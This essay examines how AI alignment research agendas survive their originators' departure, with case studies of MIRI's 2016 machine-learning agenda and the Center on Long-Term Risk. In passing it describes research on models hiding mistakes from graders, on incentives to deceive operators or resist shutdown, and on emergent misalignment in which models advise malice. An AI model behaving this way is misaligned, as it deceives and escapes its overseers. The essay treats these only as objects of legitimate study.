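# Documentation, co-leadership and spin-outs: keeping an AI alignment research agenda going after its originator leaves

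## What a research agenda is and what is lost when its originator leaves

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act according to the goals, values and intentions of the people they serve. Tests can reveal failures, but nobody can yet guarantee that an advanced system will behave well in situations unlike those it was trained on. Researchers disagree about how to solve this problem, and much of their work follows competing research agendas.

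A research agenda is a stated problem, a reason for thinking it matters, and an approach to solving it that guides several projects. The originator is the person (or the few people) who framed the agenda and first set its direction. A research line is the work people do under an agenda over time, regardless of who they are or who employs them. Many alignment agendas began with one person and depended on that person's judgment for years. A line has what managers call key-person dependence if the work would stop or lose direction when one particular person left. Teams try to reduce this dependence by writing the agenda down, preparing other people to lead, and moving into organisations of their own.

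### The parts of an agenda

A usable agenda contains a problem, a reason for the approach, a sequence of bets (projects that may well fail), and some criteria for dropping a bet. Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 by researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the research group Timaeus, has published an agenda with most of these parts. The problem it addresses is that AI companies' methods work but give no principled reason to expect good behaviour in the lab to carry over to large, long tasks in the world. The founders chose theory because they think it might supply such a reason, and because they think a proof screens out false progress better than another experiment does. The bets range from the mathematics of how neural networks learn to methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and the founders concede that all of them could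 fail. The founding announcement sets no threshold for dropping any of them.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of neural networks, gives an example of such thresholds. It recommends putting a time limit on open-ended exploration, then checking the idea on a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. It also recommends trying the simplest methods on that task first and building something new only if those fail.

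An invented example shows how much of an agenda can be written down. Suppose a researcher named Lind worries that a model rewarded in training for pleasing its graders will learn to hide mistakes from them. She thinks this habit will be easiest to study when it first appears, while the model is still bad at it. She plans to train small models on coding tasks with planted errors, save a copy every thousand steps, and find the step at which hiding begins. Next she will look for a pattern inside the network that appears before the hiding does, then check whether the same pattern predicts hiding in a model ten times larger. If after six months no pattern predicts hiding better than asking the model whether it made a mistake, she will drop the search.

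That paragraph is a complete agenda, and Lind's code and saved models fit on a disk. Suppose she leaves, and her successor runs the first bet and finds that hiding appears at step 9,000, vanishes by step 12,000 and then comes back. The plan covers success and failure, but this result is neither. Lind might have recognised it as an artefact of the way she planted the errors, or she might have thought it the most interesting thing in the project and dropped everything else to pursue it. She also knew that she had chosen coding tasks because she had first spent two weeks on arithmetic and could not tell the models' honest mistakes from their concealments.

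All of this is tacit knowledge, the know-how and judgment that a person uses but has not written down. Lind could have recorded the two wasted weeks in ten minutes, but she might not have been able to explain in writing how she spots an artefact. Resolution's founders describe this second, harder kind of knowledge when they say that current AI systems still do not know which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. People learn this, they say, through long experience and intensive mentorship. They add that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

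### What can leave with a person

When the originator leaves, an agenda first loses the person who chose the next problem and judged the results, as it did with Lind. Losing that judgment is unusually serious in alignment, because outsiders have so little to check the work against. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith contrasts fields where a clear number either improves or does not with fields where scientists have to weigh the evidence in the usual way, and worries that some alignment research is harder to evaluate than either. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, is more pessimistic. In *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he imagines officials hearing one team boast of how rarely its AI uses bad words, another report that its AI cannot yet deceive people, and a third promise that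 AIs will solve the problem themselves. He expects that the officials could not tell a real solution from a false one. Soares was writing about regulators, but a manager who inherits an agenda faces a smaller version of the same problem, and may have no one who can tell whether the last two years of results were progress.

Funders also put their trust in people. Resolution's founders cite the scientific reputations of their senior researchers as a reason theorists will join. Geoffrey Irving worked on the early development of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers), and Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on alignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reports that within a couple of months the organisation had raised $160 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, merged with Timaeus and grown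 to nearly 30 staff. An organisation that young has few results of its own, so the funder was presumably backing the people and the plan.

Several of AISI's alignment researchers went with Irving, its chief scientist, when he left. A team that loses people this way has to replace them from a small pool of experienced researchers. Resolution's founders call this shortage a bottleneck for new teams and admit that their own hiring may make it worse.

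Access to models usually belongs to the employer. An originator who leaves an AI company loses access to its unreleased models, while the colleagues who stay keep it. Outside the companies, access may depend on one person's contacts, or on security that a small group cannot afford. Resolution's founders expect some companies to withhold their newest models from independent groups that have not invested heavily in security. How much losing access matters depends on the agenda. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving writes that when he left Google DeepMind he believed most of the safety research he cared about fitted better inside an AI company. He now calls that "a bad take". Some work does go most smoothly there, such as full-scale training runs or studies that need complete access to the internals of the newest models, but he thinks people inside the companies too easily assume that most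 safety research is like this.

### How originators leave

In a full departure, the originator stops both directing the agenda and working on it. Many exits are not full departures, because the person changes employer and continues the work at the new one.

An originator who leaves can continue the agenda most easily at another laboratory, since it will have large models as well. The news site Obsolete reported that John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led alignment work there, left in August 2024 for Anthropic, a rival started by people who had earlier left OpenAI's safety staff. After such a move, the old team keeps its code and computers, but the active work on the agenda may now be happening elsewhere.

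People who move into government tend to end up further from research. Irving recounts in *Why I joined AISI* that he had led alignment teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and he saw the move as setting technical safety work aside to advise on policy. At first about 80% of his technical advising was on the narrow subject of safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). By the end about 80% was broad advice across most of the institute's research teams, and the remaining fifth was on alignment. But some people return from government. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He now leads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, according to the introduction to his lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds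 the alarm* (2026). A team whose originator leaves for government therefore cannot be sure whether it is replacing them permanently or only until they return.

Others start a new organization, as Irving did after AISI. This has become common across AI. The Economist counted 29 new research laboratories in two years, which together raised $23 billion (cited in Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). This kind of departure probably harms the remaining team most, because a founder needs staff and money at once and knows whom to ask.

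The reason an originator leaves also matters, because someone who leaves in protest is less likely to spend the following year answering a successor's questions. Irving left AISI for family reasons and stayed on as an adviser. Alex Turner is one of the two originators of shard theory, an account of how training gives a learner many small drives tied to particular situations. He resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026 over its Pentagon contract, which he said lacked binding restrictions against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, as Shapira recounts in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*.

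An originator can also abandon an agenda while staying at the same organization. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had set out to reverse-engineer neural networks, which meant working out in full what a trained network computes. In late 2025 the team gave up that ambition for work it could test against concrete safety goals on present-day models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites a case at Anthropic in which a simple way of adjusting a model's internal activity did better than more complex methods. The team kept its skills, staff and access, but anyone who still believed in the old agenda had lost its sponsor.

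When an originator dies, there is no handover, and the successor has only what the originator wrote down or had already taught to somebody. Peter Eckersley, who had hoped that the AI Objectives Institute would "course-correct" the development of AI, died in September 2022, and the entrepreneur Deger Turan took over (IAPP, *AI Objectives Institute looks to course correct AI development*, 2023).

### Do alignment researchers stack?

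All these losses would matter less if alignment researchers were roughly interchangeable. Soares argued in 2023 that they are not, and that they "don't seem to stack". Researchers stack if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time.

His first premise is that skilled newcomers with a vision of their own push in a new direction and don't speed up the existing ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Christiano each had a programme, and progress on one did little for the other. His second premise is that people who join an existing programme make useful incremental progress, but the programme still depends on the person with the vision for the most important steps.

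Both rest on a view about what kind of labour alignment needs, which Soares has illustrated with a toy model. Suppose the whole job takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four serial blocks of 25 years each, which hiring can't shorten because each step depends on having understood the one before. If advanced AI is 26 years away, losing two years leaves too little time to finish the serial blocks, even if all 900 person-years of divisible work get done in exchange. He thinks observing how today's systems behave is closest to the divisible kind of work, and finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is closest to the serial kind.

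Soares was arguing about how long alignment will take, but his argument also suggests that succession will be difficult. A 25-year block is far longer than Christiano's four years at OpenAI or Irving's two at AISI, so somebody will have to hand on the work that most needs continuity, perhaps several times. By the first premise, a person good enough to take it over will probably want to do something else. Soares does not regard that as pure loss. He reads the history of mathematics and physics as a series of subtly bad framings that a new generation learned from and then replaced.

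Some commenters replied that a young field ought to look like this, because when nobody knows which approach will work, ten able people on ten approaches are better than ten on one. Others had already argued for a variety of approaches on separate grounds. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) complained that what mentorship existed steered newcomers towards a few established directions, and the company, an alignment start-up, set up an incubator called Refine to produce new ones. *When do we want all our research eggs in the same paradigm basket?* argues that using many methods is more valuable when evidence is scattered than when it is concentrated in one place. The commenters' reply is a good one for the field as a whole, but it doesn't help any particular agenda, which can end when its originator loses interest even if the field is healthy.

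Other commenters disputed the cause. They argued that knowledge stays in the heads of a few people because nobody is paid to write it down, and that researchers who cannot get at one another's ideas naturally work apart. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) had described this mechanism years earlier for research in general. Explaining an idea takes its author the same effort however many people read it, but every reader has to work to understand it. In a group of N researchers who all want to follow each other's work, each writes one explanation and has to digest N − 1. If digesting one takes effort b, each person's reading load grows as bN, and careful explanation reduces b. Past a certain group size, people specialise to limit their reading, and the field fragments.

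From outside, that fragmentation would look just like a failure to stack. It is easier to fix, though how much easier is uncertain. Olah and Carter think most good researchers would be glad to explain their ideas but cannot justify taking the time from new results. They base this on their own experience, not a survey. They also say that a good explanation can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, and that non-experts cannot write one. The work therefore falls on the originator, who is already short of time. Money would have saved Lind's two weeks of arithmetic, but it is much less clear that it would have captured her ability to spot an artefact, which is the part that matters if Soares is right about the bottleneck.

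### What each remedy could repair

Documentation, which here includes published open problems, courses and shared code as well as the written agenda, can preserve the reasons for past choices and a list of next problems. It also gives recruits a way to learn the work without relying on the originator. Deputies are seconds-in-command who can take over the direction of the research as well as its administration, while co-leads share authority over a team at the same time. Deputies and co-leads are the most likely to replace lost judgment, because they learn it by working beside the person who has it, and funders and staff get to know them before they are needed. In a spin-out, a team leaves its host to become a separate legal organisation with its own board and funds, as ARC Evals did when it became METR. This can turn funders' trust in a person into trust in an institution and let the team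 negotiate its own access to models, but it cannot supply judgment that nobody on the team has.

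## How to tell whether a research line has survived

Someone who says that an alignment agenda outlived its originator may mean only that people still cite its papers, or that its organisation still has an office. To compare cases fairly, readers need questions they can answer from public sources, such as papers, staff pages, grant announcements and what the people involved wrote at the time.

### Five questions

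1. Has the originator fully departed? A new title or a seat on the board does not count if the person still steers the work.
2. Are there new results at least two years later? Much of what a team publishes in the first year was under way before the originator left.
3. Did people outside the originator's supervision choose the problems as well as produce the results? Lind's successor could have run every experiment in her plan without ever having to pick one.
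4. Is the central question the same, and if not, did the successors say why they replaced it? An agenda ought to change when the evidence goes against it. If nobody gives a reason, though, an outsider cannot distinguish a revision from a group that kept the name and did something else.
5. Does the line have its own staff and money? The money can be a share of a larger organisation's budget, but working on this line has to be somebody's job.

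Two years is a compromise. Five years would be better proof, but the field is so young that few cases would be left to judge.

The answers lead to one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Continued | The originator has fully departed. Two or more years later, people with paid time for the work choose and solve new problems under the same central question. |
| Changed | As for "continued", except that the successors have replaced the central question and given their reasons. |
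| Moved with the originator | The originator pursues the line for a new employer, and the new results come from the originator's new team. |
| Stopped | The originator has left, two years have passed, and nobody with paid time produces new results under the agenda. |
| Untested | The originator still directs the line or works on it where it began, or fully departed less than two years ago. |

Some cases don't fit neatly into one row. If an originator takes the work elsewhere and the old team also spends two years choosing and solving its own problems, the line has continued, because the team has passed the harder test. If a team drops the central question without explanation, the line has stopped, even if the team stays busy. A verdict of "untested" is not a criticism. METR would get it even if it were in excellent health, because its founder is still there.

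### Organisations and texts outlast research

An organisation's health is poor evidence about any one of its research lines. MIRI (2024) told supporters that it would probably put policy and communications ahead of research from then on. In June 2024 its agent foundations team, which worked on the mathematics of idealised reasoners, left to work independently, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology first written by Issa Rice. MIRI itself carried on and ran a fundraiser in 2025.

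Texts last even more easily, since they need no staff. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out a research agenda that MIRI cut back a year later. The same survey reappeared as a book chapter (Taylor, 2020) three years after its lead author, Jessica Taylor, had left MIRI. Anyone counting publications by date would take the chapter as evidence that the research was still going.

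Researchers can use an agenda's ideas and tools without pursuing the agenda itself. One example is Taylor's "quantilizer", from the 2016 paper. A system that always takes the highest-scoring action it can find is dangerous when the score leaves out something that matters. A quantilizer instead ranks the possible actions by their chance of success and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. It therefore picks any given action at most 100 times as often as a purely random choice would, so the expected harm that the score misses is at most 100 times that of a random choice. This helps only if random choices are very safe to begin with, and Taylor and colleagues say the main problem is defining a pool of actions that is safe to sample from and still likely to contain a solution. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues cite the idea in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018).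 A citation like this shows that the idea is useful, but not whether anyone is still pursuing the agenda.

### Two ways to misread a case

Surviving agendas are much easier to find than dead ones. Suppose that 20 agendas lose their originators and five continue. Those five have websites, job adverts and new papers. Of the other 15, three end with a public explanation and 12 go quiet. Someone who collects every case they can find will count five survivors out of eight and estimate a survival rate of 63%, when the true rate is 25%. Anything the five have in common, such as a good course or a well-prepared deputy, will look like the reason they lasted, even if most of the 12 that went quiet had it too. The remedy is to list all the agendas published in a given year and follow each one, including those nobody mentions any more.

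The other mistake is to blame a departure for the end of an agenda that was already failing. Researchers tend to leave work that is going badly, so the departure and the end of the agenda come close together even when neither caused the other. A manager who misreads such a case might train a deputy for a project that ought to close. To tell whether the departure ended the agenda, one would want either a judgement of its progress made beforehand by someone who did not expect the departure, or a capable successor who gave the same problems a fair try. MIRI's machine-learning agenda is a good test because MIRI published forecasts before its researchers left and a review afterwards.

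### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

In May 2016 MIRI assigned half its team to a new programme (MIRI, 2016). This programme was about what to do if techniques similar to the machine learning of the time led to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most kinds of thinking. MIRI's other research made no assumption about whether advanced AI would resemble that machine learning. MIRI described the new programme's scenario to donors as a relatively pessimistic one, in which there might be little time before AGI arrived and the systems would be no more principled than existing deep learning.

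The paper followed in July. Its eight problems are these:

1. Inductive ambiguity identification: making a classifier notice when its training data do not settle a case. If every tank it has seen was under cloud and every other object in sunshine, it should ask a person about a tank in the sun.
2. Robust human imitation: training a system to do a hard task as a trusted person would, with some guarantee that it will.
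3. Informed oversight: getting a system to supply what its overseer needs to judge it. A system that writes stories might also list the works it copied from.
4. Generalizable environmental goals: making a system want a sandwich to be in the room, when it could settle for fooling the camera.
5. Conservative concepts: having a system that has studied 100 burritos make ordinary ones, and no tiny ones that technically qualify.
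6. Impact measures: penalising large side effects, such as stripping the neighbours' houses for materials to build a new one.
7. Mild optimization: making a system stop once it has met its goal well enough.
8. Averting instrumental incentives: removing a system's default reasons to deceive its operators, compete for resources or resist shutdown.

Some of these are about stating the right goal, which MIRI called value specification. Others are about limiting the damage when the stated goal is wrong, which MIRI called error tolerance.

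Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch were to spend most of their time on the programme for at least a year. Many of the initial ideas came from Yudkowsky, the paper's fourth author, and from Christiano, but Taylor led the work and is the best candidate for originator. In a public question session that October, MIRI (2016) said that two hires had already signed up for agent foundations and that it hoped the next couple would be on the machine-learning side. Soares, who then ran MIRI, said in the same session that the programme was a natural result of hiring researchers with their own perspectives, not a shift in strategy. An organisation that gains an agenda by hiring researchers can easily lose it when they leave.

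MIRI lost this research line in 14 months. Its *July 2017 Newsletter* reported that Taylor and LaVictoire had left, that four researchers had joined, and that MIRI's priorities had shifted somewhat to reflect these changes. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* adds that Critch had taken a leave of absence, so all three people assigned to the agenda were gone, at least temporarily. MIRI's review of 2017 says that they had moved on to other projects and names no successor to Taylor.

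### Difficulty or departure?

The same review, which MIRI published late in 2018, gives two accounts of what happened but does not connect them. In the part about research, MIRI says it reduced its focus on the agenda because the work had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas, though it still thought the problems highly important and regularly came back to them. In the part about money, MIRI says the researchers' move to other projects, "on good terms", caused the year's largest departure from planned spending.

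Two other explanations, a lack of money and a loss of relevance, are easy to rule out. MIRI raised about $5.8 million in 2017 and spent just under $2.1 million. In its *2017 Updates and Strategy*, written before the departures, staff said they now expected AGI sooner and thought it more likely than before to resemble present-day machine learning, which was the scenario the agenda had been written for.

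The same document has the best evidence that the agenda was already in trouble. Soares scored MIRI's progress in each research area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Most of the machine-learning agenda fell under error tolerance and value specification. MIRI had forecast a 3 in both for 2016, but they got a 1 and a 2. In March 2017 Soares forecast a 1 in both for the year ahead. Taylor had been working on another problem, how an idealised method of prediction might give rise to misaligned subagents. Taylor had also co-written MIRI's 2016 paper on logical induction, a theory of reasoning under mathematical uncertainty.

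This makes it likely that the difficulties came before the resignations, but it does not show that they caused the agenda to end. Soares based his forecasts on both how hard each area looked and how many hours MIRI would put into it, so a 1 could mean a hopeless problem or a promising one that nobody had time for. Taylor's change of subject is just as ambiguous. It might have been a sensible response to problems that were not yielding, or an early stage of Taylor's departure, which followed some months later.

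The later scores don't show whether the machine-learning agenda survived, because MIRI had reorganised its categories by the time of the review. Error tolerance and value specification no longer appear. In its December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) had placed most of the agenda, which it had just cut back, under a new heading, robust delegation. The review gives robust delegation a 4 for 2017, against a forecast of 1, but this isn't clear evidence of progress on the machine-learning agenda, because the heading also covers work from agent foundations. Its scores for 2015 and 2016 are the ones MIRI had earlier given to Vingean reflection, a part of agent foundations about reasoning over the behaviour of smarter reasoners. The first achievement the review lists under it is progress on the "tiling problem", which also came from agent foundations.

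Whether a problem is tractable also depends on who is working on it, and the people who judged this agenda in 2018 had stayed at MIRI and were working on other things. If Taylor and LaVictoire had the best ideas for solving the eight problems, the problems would have become less tractable when they left. A new lead working full-time for a year might have settled whether the problems were tractable, but MIRI did not appoint one.

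### Did anyone else take up the eight problems?

Impact measures have the clearest later history. Armstrong and Levinstein had already proposed a method before MIRI's paper appeared. The designer chooses a few features V that summarise the state of the world. The system predicts V under its plan π, and again under a null policy ∅, a baseline such as doing nothing. The impact is the distance D between the two predictions, and the system then maximises

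reward(π) − λ · D( P(V | π), P(V | ∅) )

where λ sets how heavily impact counts. Taylor and colleagues pointed out a flaw. A system told to build a house with little impact could improve its score by building the house and then keeping the owner out, because a person who moves into a new home changes a great deal. They suggested treating whatever follows causally from the finished house as intended, and penalising the rest.

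Others kept working on the general problem. Krakovna and colleagues cite MIRI's paper in their 2018 work on penalising side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) thanks Critch, among others, for ideas and feedback, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported two of its researchers. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) cites Taylor, and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) discusses the problems with such penalties. So new results appeared more than two years after the departures, from people Taylor did not supervise and with money from outside MIRI.

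It is much less clear that these results descend from MIRI's agenda. A month before MIRI's paper came out, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already proposed using many tasks to learn a penalty for impact, and discouraging an AI from getting into positions where it could easily cause side effects. The two agendas developed together. Christiano contributed to both, and MIRI's launch announcement thanked Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who led the other agenda, for valuable discussion. In its short account of impact minimisation, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) credits Armstrong and Levinstein, then Krakovna and colleagues, and does not mention MIRI's agenda. This research would very probably exist even if Taylor's programme had never started.

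The same doubt applies to at least three of the other areas. Taylor and colleagues say that ambiguity identification poses the same underlying technical challenge as robustness to unfamiliar data, a problem in *Concrete Problems*. They also relate informed oversight to that paper's problem of supervising AI when human feedback is expensive, and environmental goals to its problem of AI that tampers with its own reward. Later work on any of these areas could have come from either paper or from neither.

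Research on side effects has also moved away from MIRI's original question, which was what sort of penalty would make a system pursue its goals with few side effects. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) argues that knowing which motives an AI should have does not show how to train them into it, and that most of the work towards a low-impact superintelligence therefore begins with understanding how AI generalises from its training. If impact measures were a separate agenda, this argument would be a stated reason for replacing its central question, and the verdict could be "changed".

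MIRI's agenda as a whole counts as "stopped" because after July 2017 nobody had the job of asking the question its problems shared. The agenda was a bet that one group could make progress on eight connected problems by asking, for each, whether a solution would still hold for systems far more capable than today's.

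## Deciding whether an agenda should be continued

Documentation, deputies and spin-outs preserve bad agendas as well as good ones, so whoever controls the budget should first decide whether the agenda is worth continuing. MIRI's machine-learning agenda ended without anyone settling whether it deserved to. The opposite mistake is to put work and money into continuing an agenda whose central idea is wrong.

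### Reasons to continue and reasons to stop

The best reason to continue an agenda is what the team has learned, which is easy to confuse with what it has spent. The money spent on Lind's experiments can't be recovered, so it isn't a reason to spend more. But if her successor knows that arithmetic tasks don't work, the next result will cost less to produce. One test is to ask how long a competent new team would need to reach the point where the present team could start tomorrow. If it would need only two weeks, the present team has little knowledge worth preserving.

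The same estimate helps in deciding whether to maintain a line of research that nobody needs now but somebody may want later. Suppose that keeping two researchers on it for a year takes two person-years, and rebuilding the team from nothing would take six. Keeping them is then worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the field will want the work resumed, even if they produce nothing in the meantime.

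An agenda can also be worth continuing because it differs from other approaches. Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If that is right, an approach that is unlikely to succeed may still deserve funding, provided it would work where the others fail. The argument is much weaker for an agenda that relies on the same assumptions as several others.

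However, the person who takes over an agenda gives up whatever they would have done instead, and budgets don't record that loss. The field has few people who can choose good problems for an inherited agenda, and they could probably choose good problems for a new one too.

Continuing an agenda can also prolong work on a wrong idea. People who join an agenda mostly believe in it already, and soon their salaries depend on it. An originator has the standing to say that the idea has failed, as Nanda did at Google DeepMind, but a successor whom the board hired to carry on the work will find that much harder to say.

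The remaining objection is that AI systems may soon do most of the research, in which case an agenda that needs ten more years of human work seems not worth continuing. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a badly incomplete agenda can direct those systems to a problem they would otherwise have to choose for themselves. One commenter on the post answered that short timelines still make such work less useful, probably by a factor of ten. Either way, the post's argument supports writing an agenda down more than it supports keeping a team on it.

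Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each timeline by its probability and by how much good the work could do in it. Suppose a theoretical agenda is worth 10 units if humans have ten years to finish it and 1 unit if they have three, while a project on today's models is worth 2 units on the long timeline and 5 on the short one. The theoretical agenda is the better choice if the chance of the short timeline is below two thirds. Two managers who agree on these values but put that chance at 60% and 70% would therefore make opposite decisions.

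### What happens to a field when its star dies

The best evidence on whether research needs its leaders comes from biomedicine. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) draws on a list of 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, 452 of whom died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61.

Next they mapped the small fields these people had worked in. They started with each paper a star had published as last author, the position biologists give to the head of the laboratory, in their last five years. An algorithm then collected the papers closest to it in subject, based on keywords, titles and abstracts, not on who had cited or worked with whom. This gave 3,076 subfields, with an average of 76 papers each by the year the star died.

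For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues built 31,142 subfields around papers by stars who were still alive. Each paper appeared in the same journal and year as a dead star's paper, and had a similar number of authors and citations and a star of similar age. A 1998 paper from Ira Herskowitz's yeast laboratory, for example, had ten matches, one of them about hepatitis C. The researchers then compared the change in output after each death with the change over the same years in the matched subfields, which removes the ordinary rise and decline of a research topic. They left out the star's own papers so that the death could not reduce the count directly.

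Papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7%, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Because co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, a subfield that published 100 papers a year would lose about two from co-authors and gain about eight from other people. The overall rise of about 5% is too uncertain to rely on, but the subfields clearly did not collapse.

The new papers were also unusually influential. The number in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. Most of the new papers came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but used newer ideas from elsewhere. Their total output did not increase, so they published less on whatever they had been working on before.

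Few of the stars had the power to keep these people out. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on panels that review federal grant applications, and three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders preferred not to challenge a dominant figure, since the effect was largest in the fields of the most eminent stars. Surviving co-authors may also keep newcomers away. Outsiders' output grew less where the co-authors formed a close circle or had influence over grants and journals, although many of these differences were not statistically significant.

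A deputy who inherits the originator's funds and reputation is the kind of co-author who might deter outsiders, so a succession plan could prevent the 20.7% fall but also lose the better ideas that would have replaced the missing work. Preparation may not change much either. About half the stars died after a long illness, which gave them time to groom successors, and the main pattern was the same as after sudden deaths. However, nobody recorded which of them had groomed successors.

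### Does this apply to alignment?

It applies only weakly, because alignment has far fewer outsiders. American medical schools employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, while an alignment agenda may consist of three people who have all written papers together. If a share *s* of a field's papers comes from the originator's collaborators, the biomedical rates imply a total change of

8.6% × (1 − *s*) − 20.7% × *s*

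which is zero when *s* is about 29%. At 11%, as in biomedicine, the field grows. At 80%, which is more like a young alignment agenda, it shrinks by about 15%. The true rates in alignment are surely different, but a field made up mostly of collaborators has much more to lose.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields that are organised differently. They expect insiders to take over where research depends on expensive equipment. Access to the newest AI models gives insiders a similar advantage. They also suggest that gatekeeping may help a field early on by letting people build on shared assumptions. Many alignment agendas are still at that stage.

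Departure also differs from death, because an originator who moves to another laboratory keeps publishing and may deter newcomers as much as before. The study counted papers and citations, which are a poor guide to progress in a field where experts cannot agree on what progress would look like. Closing a small alignment team in the hope that outsiders will take up the problem would be rash. The study better supports considering outsiders for the lead and funding them to work on the same problem in their own way.

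### When the originator stops believing: the Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a British charity that works to reduce s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). Jesse Clifton wrote its 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, about how powerful AI systems might come into conflict and how to prevent it. He later became CLR's executive director but stepped down in January 2025 because he no longer believed in its priorities.

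Clifton had come to think that people are clueless about whether work on s-risks reduces or increases expected suffering. For instance, training AI systems to make commitments more slowly might prevent a rash threat, or might delay a promise that would have kept the peace. The other three researchers on CLR's conceptual team had reached a similar view, but the board and the rest of the staff had not.

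The board's decision was hard. The doubters were the people who had studied the question most closely, which is a reason to take their doubts seriously. But their argument applied well beyond CLR and was not about any result of its research. Clifton thought it might apply to most attempts to improve the long-term future, and he was not confident that animal welfare, the cause he was moving to, was exempt. A board can reasonably decline to close a programme over such a general objection, but it then has to find people who still believe in the work, which proved difficult at CLR.

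Tristan Cook became managing director of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), and Mia Taylor became interim research director. Both had started at CLR as summer fellows and said they owed much to Clifton. They took the objection seriously but thought the mission should continue. Within a month, they moved most of the research effort to language-model experiments that outsiders could easily understand (CLR, *2025 Plans*, 2025). They reasoned that many ways of reducing s-risks depend on AI companies, government institutes and other safety researchers, and that CLR needed a reputation with them.

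The experiments came to focus on "personas", the broad patterns of behaviour that a model picks up in training. CLR researchers had helped discover emergent misalignment, in which a model trained only to write insecure code also starts giving malicious advice and saying that AI should enslave humans. They later led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which researchers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it afterwards. In one test, all the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters. Models trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

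Mia Taylor left in August 2025. According to her *Summer Update 2025*, this was in large part because her ethical views differed from CLR's. She was the second research leader CLR had lost in eight months, and the first had doubted that the work did any good. Cook stayed on as managing director, and Niels Warncke took over the empirical research.

A smaller programme on safe Pareto improvements, led by Anthony DiGiovanni, continues work on Clifton's original question. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way AI systems bargain that leaves every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. Suppose two systems each demand 60% of a resource worth 100, and a war over it would destroy 40. If each is equally likely to win, each expects 30 from the war. They could agree in advance to make the same demands as before but, if talks fail, to accept the result of a simulated war.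 Each then expects 50, and neither has had to lower its demands or agree on what is fair. However, a system might demand more once it knows that failed talks will do less damage, and the programme studies when this would stop systems from agreeing.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, the 2020 agenda continues to influence this work above all. DiGiovanni published a new agenda for it in April 2026 and has since begun testing whether current models make commitments that would rule such bargains out. But the Center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes progress as "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity", and its *Team* page lists two conceptual researchers and four empirical ones. The line of research closest to the old agenda now depends on DiGiovanni, who was on the conceptual team that came to share Clifton's doubts.

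CLR's new leaders responded to those doubts by setting up a "strategic readiness" research programme on how to tell whether an intervention is robust enough to use. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), staff said that much of this work was not public and that they wanted to hire someone to continue it. By the following summer, CLR described its research as two streams, personas and safe Pareto improvements. Strategic readiness was not one of them, though a summer fellow was working on s-risk strategy. If the programme has shrunk, CLR has given up some of its best chance of finding out whether Clifton was right.

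The verdict is "untested". Clifton stayed on part-time to help with the handover and co-wrote research that appeared in 2025. He is now a trustee, and there is no sign that he still directs the research, but he began to leave less than two years ago. If the bargaining work keeps its staff and produces results into 2027 and beyond, the 2020 agenda will probably count as "continued", even though most of CLR's researchers now work on something else.

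### Writing a stopping condition

Clifton himself raised the question of stopping, but most leaders need more than a promise to themselves that they will stop. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997) reports experiments in which senior executives had to decide whether to abandon a failing product. They tended strongly to carry on, and neither better information nor writing their own stopping rules at the launch did much to change this. The two best remedies were having the executives commit in advance to a stopping rule set for them and bringing in a new person to make the decision. Bringing in a new person worked slightly better, but no remedy removed the bias completely.

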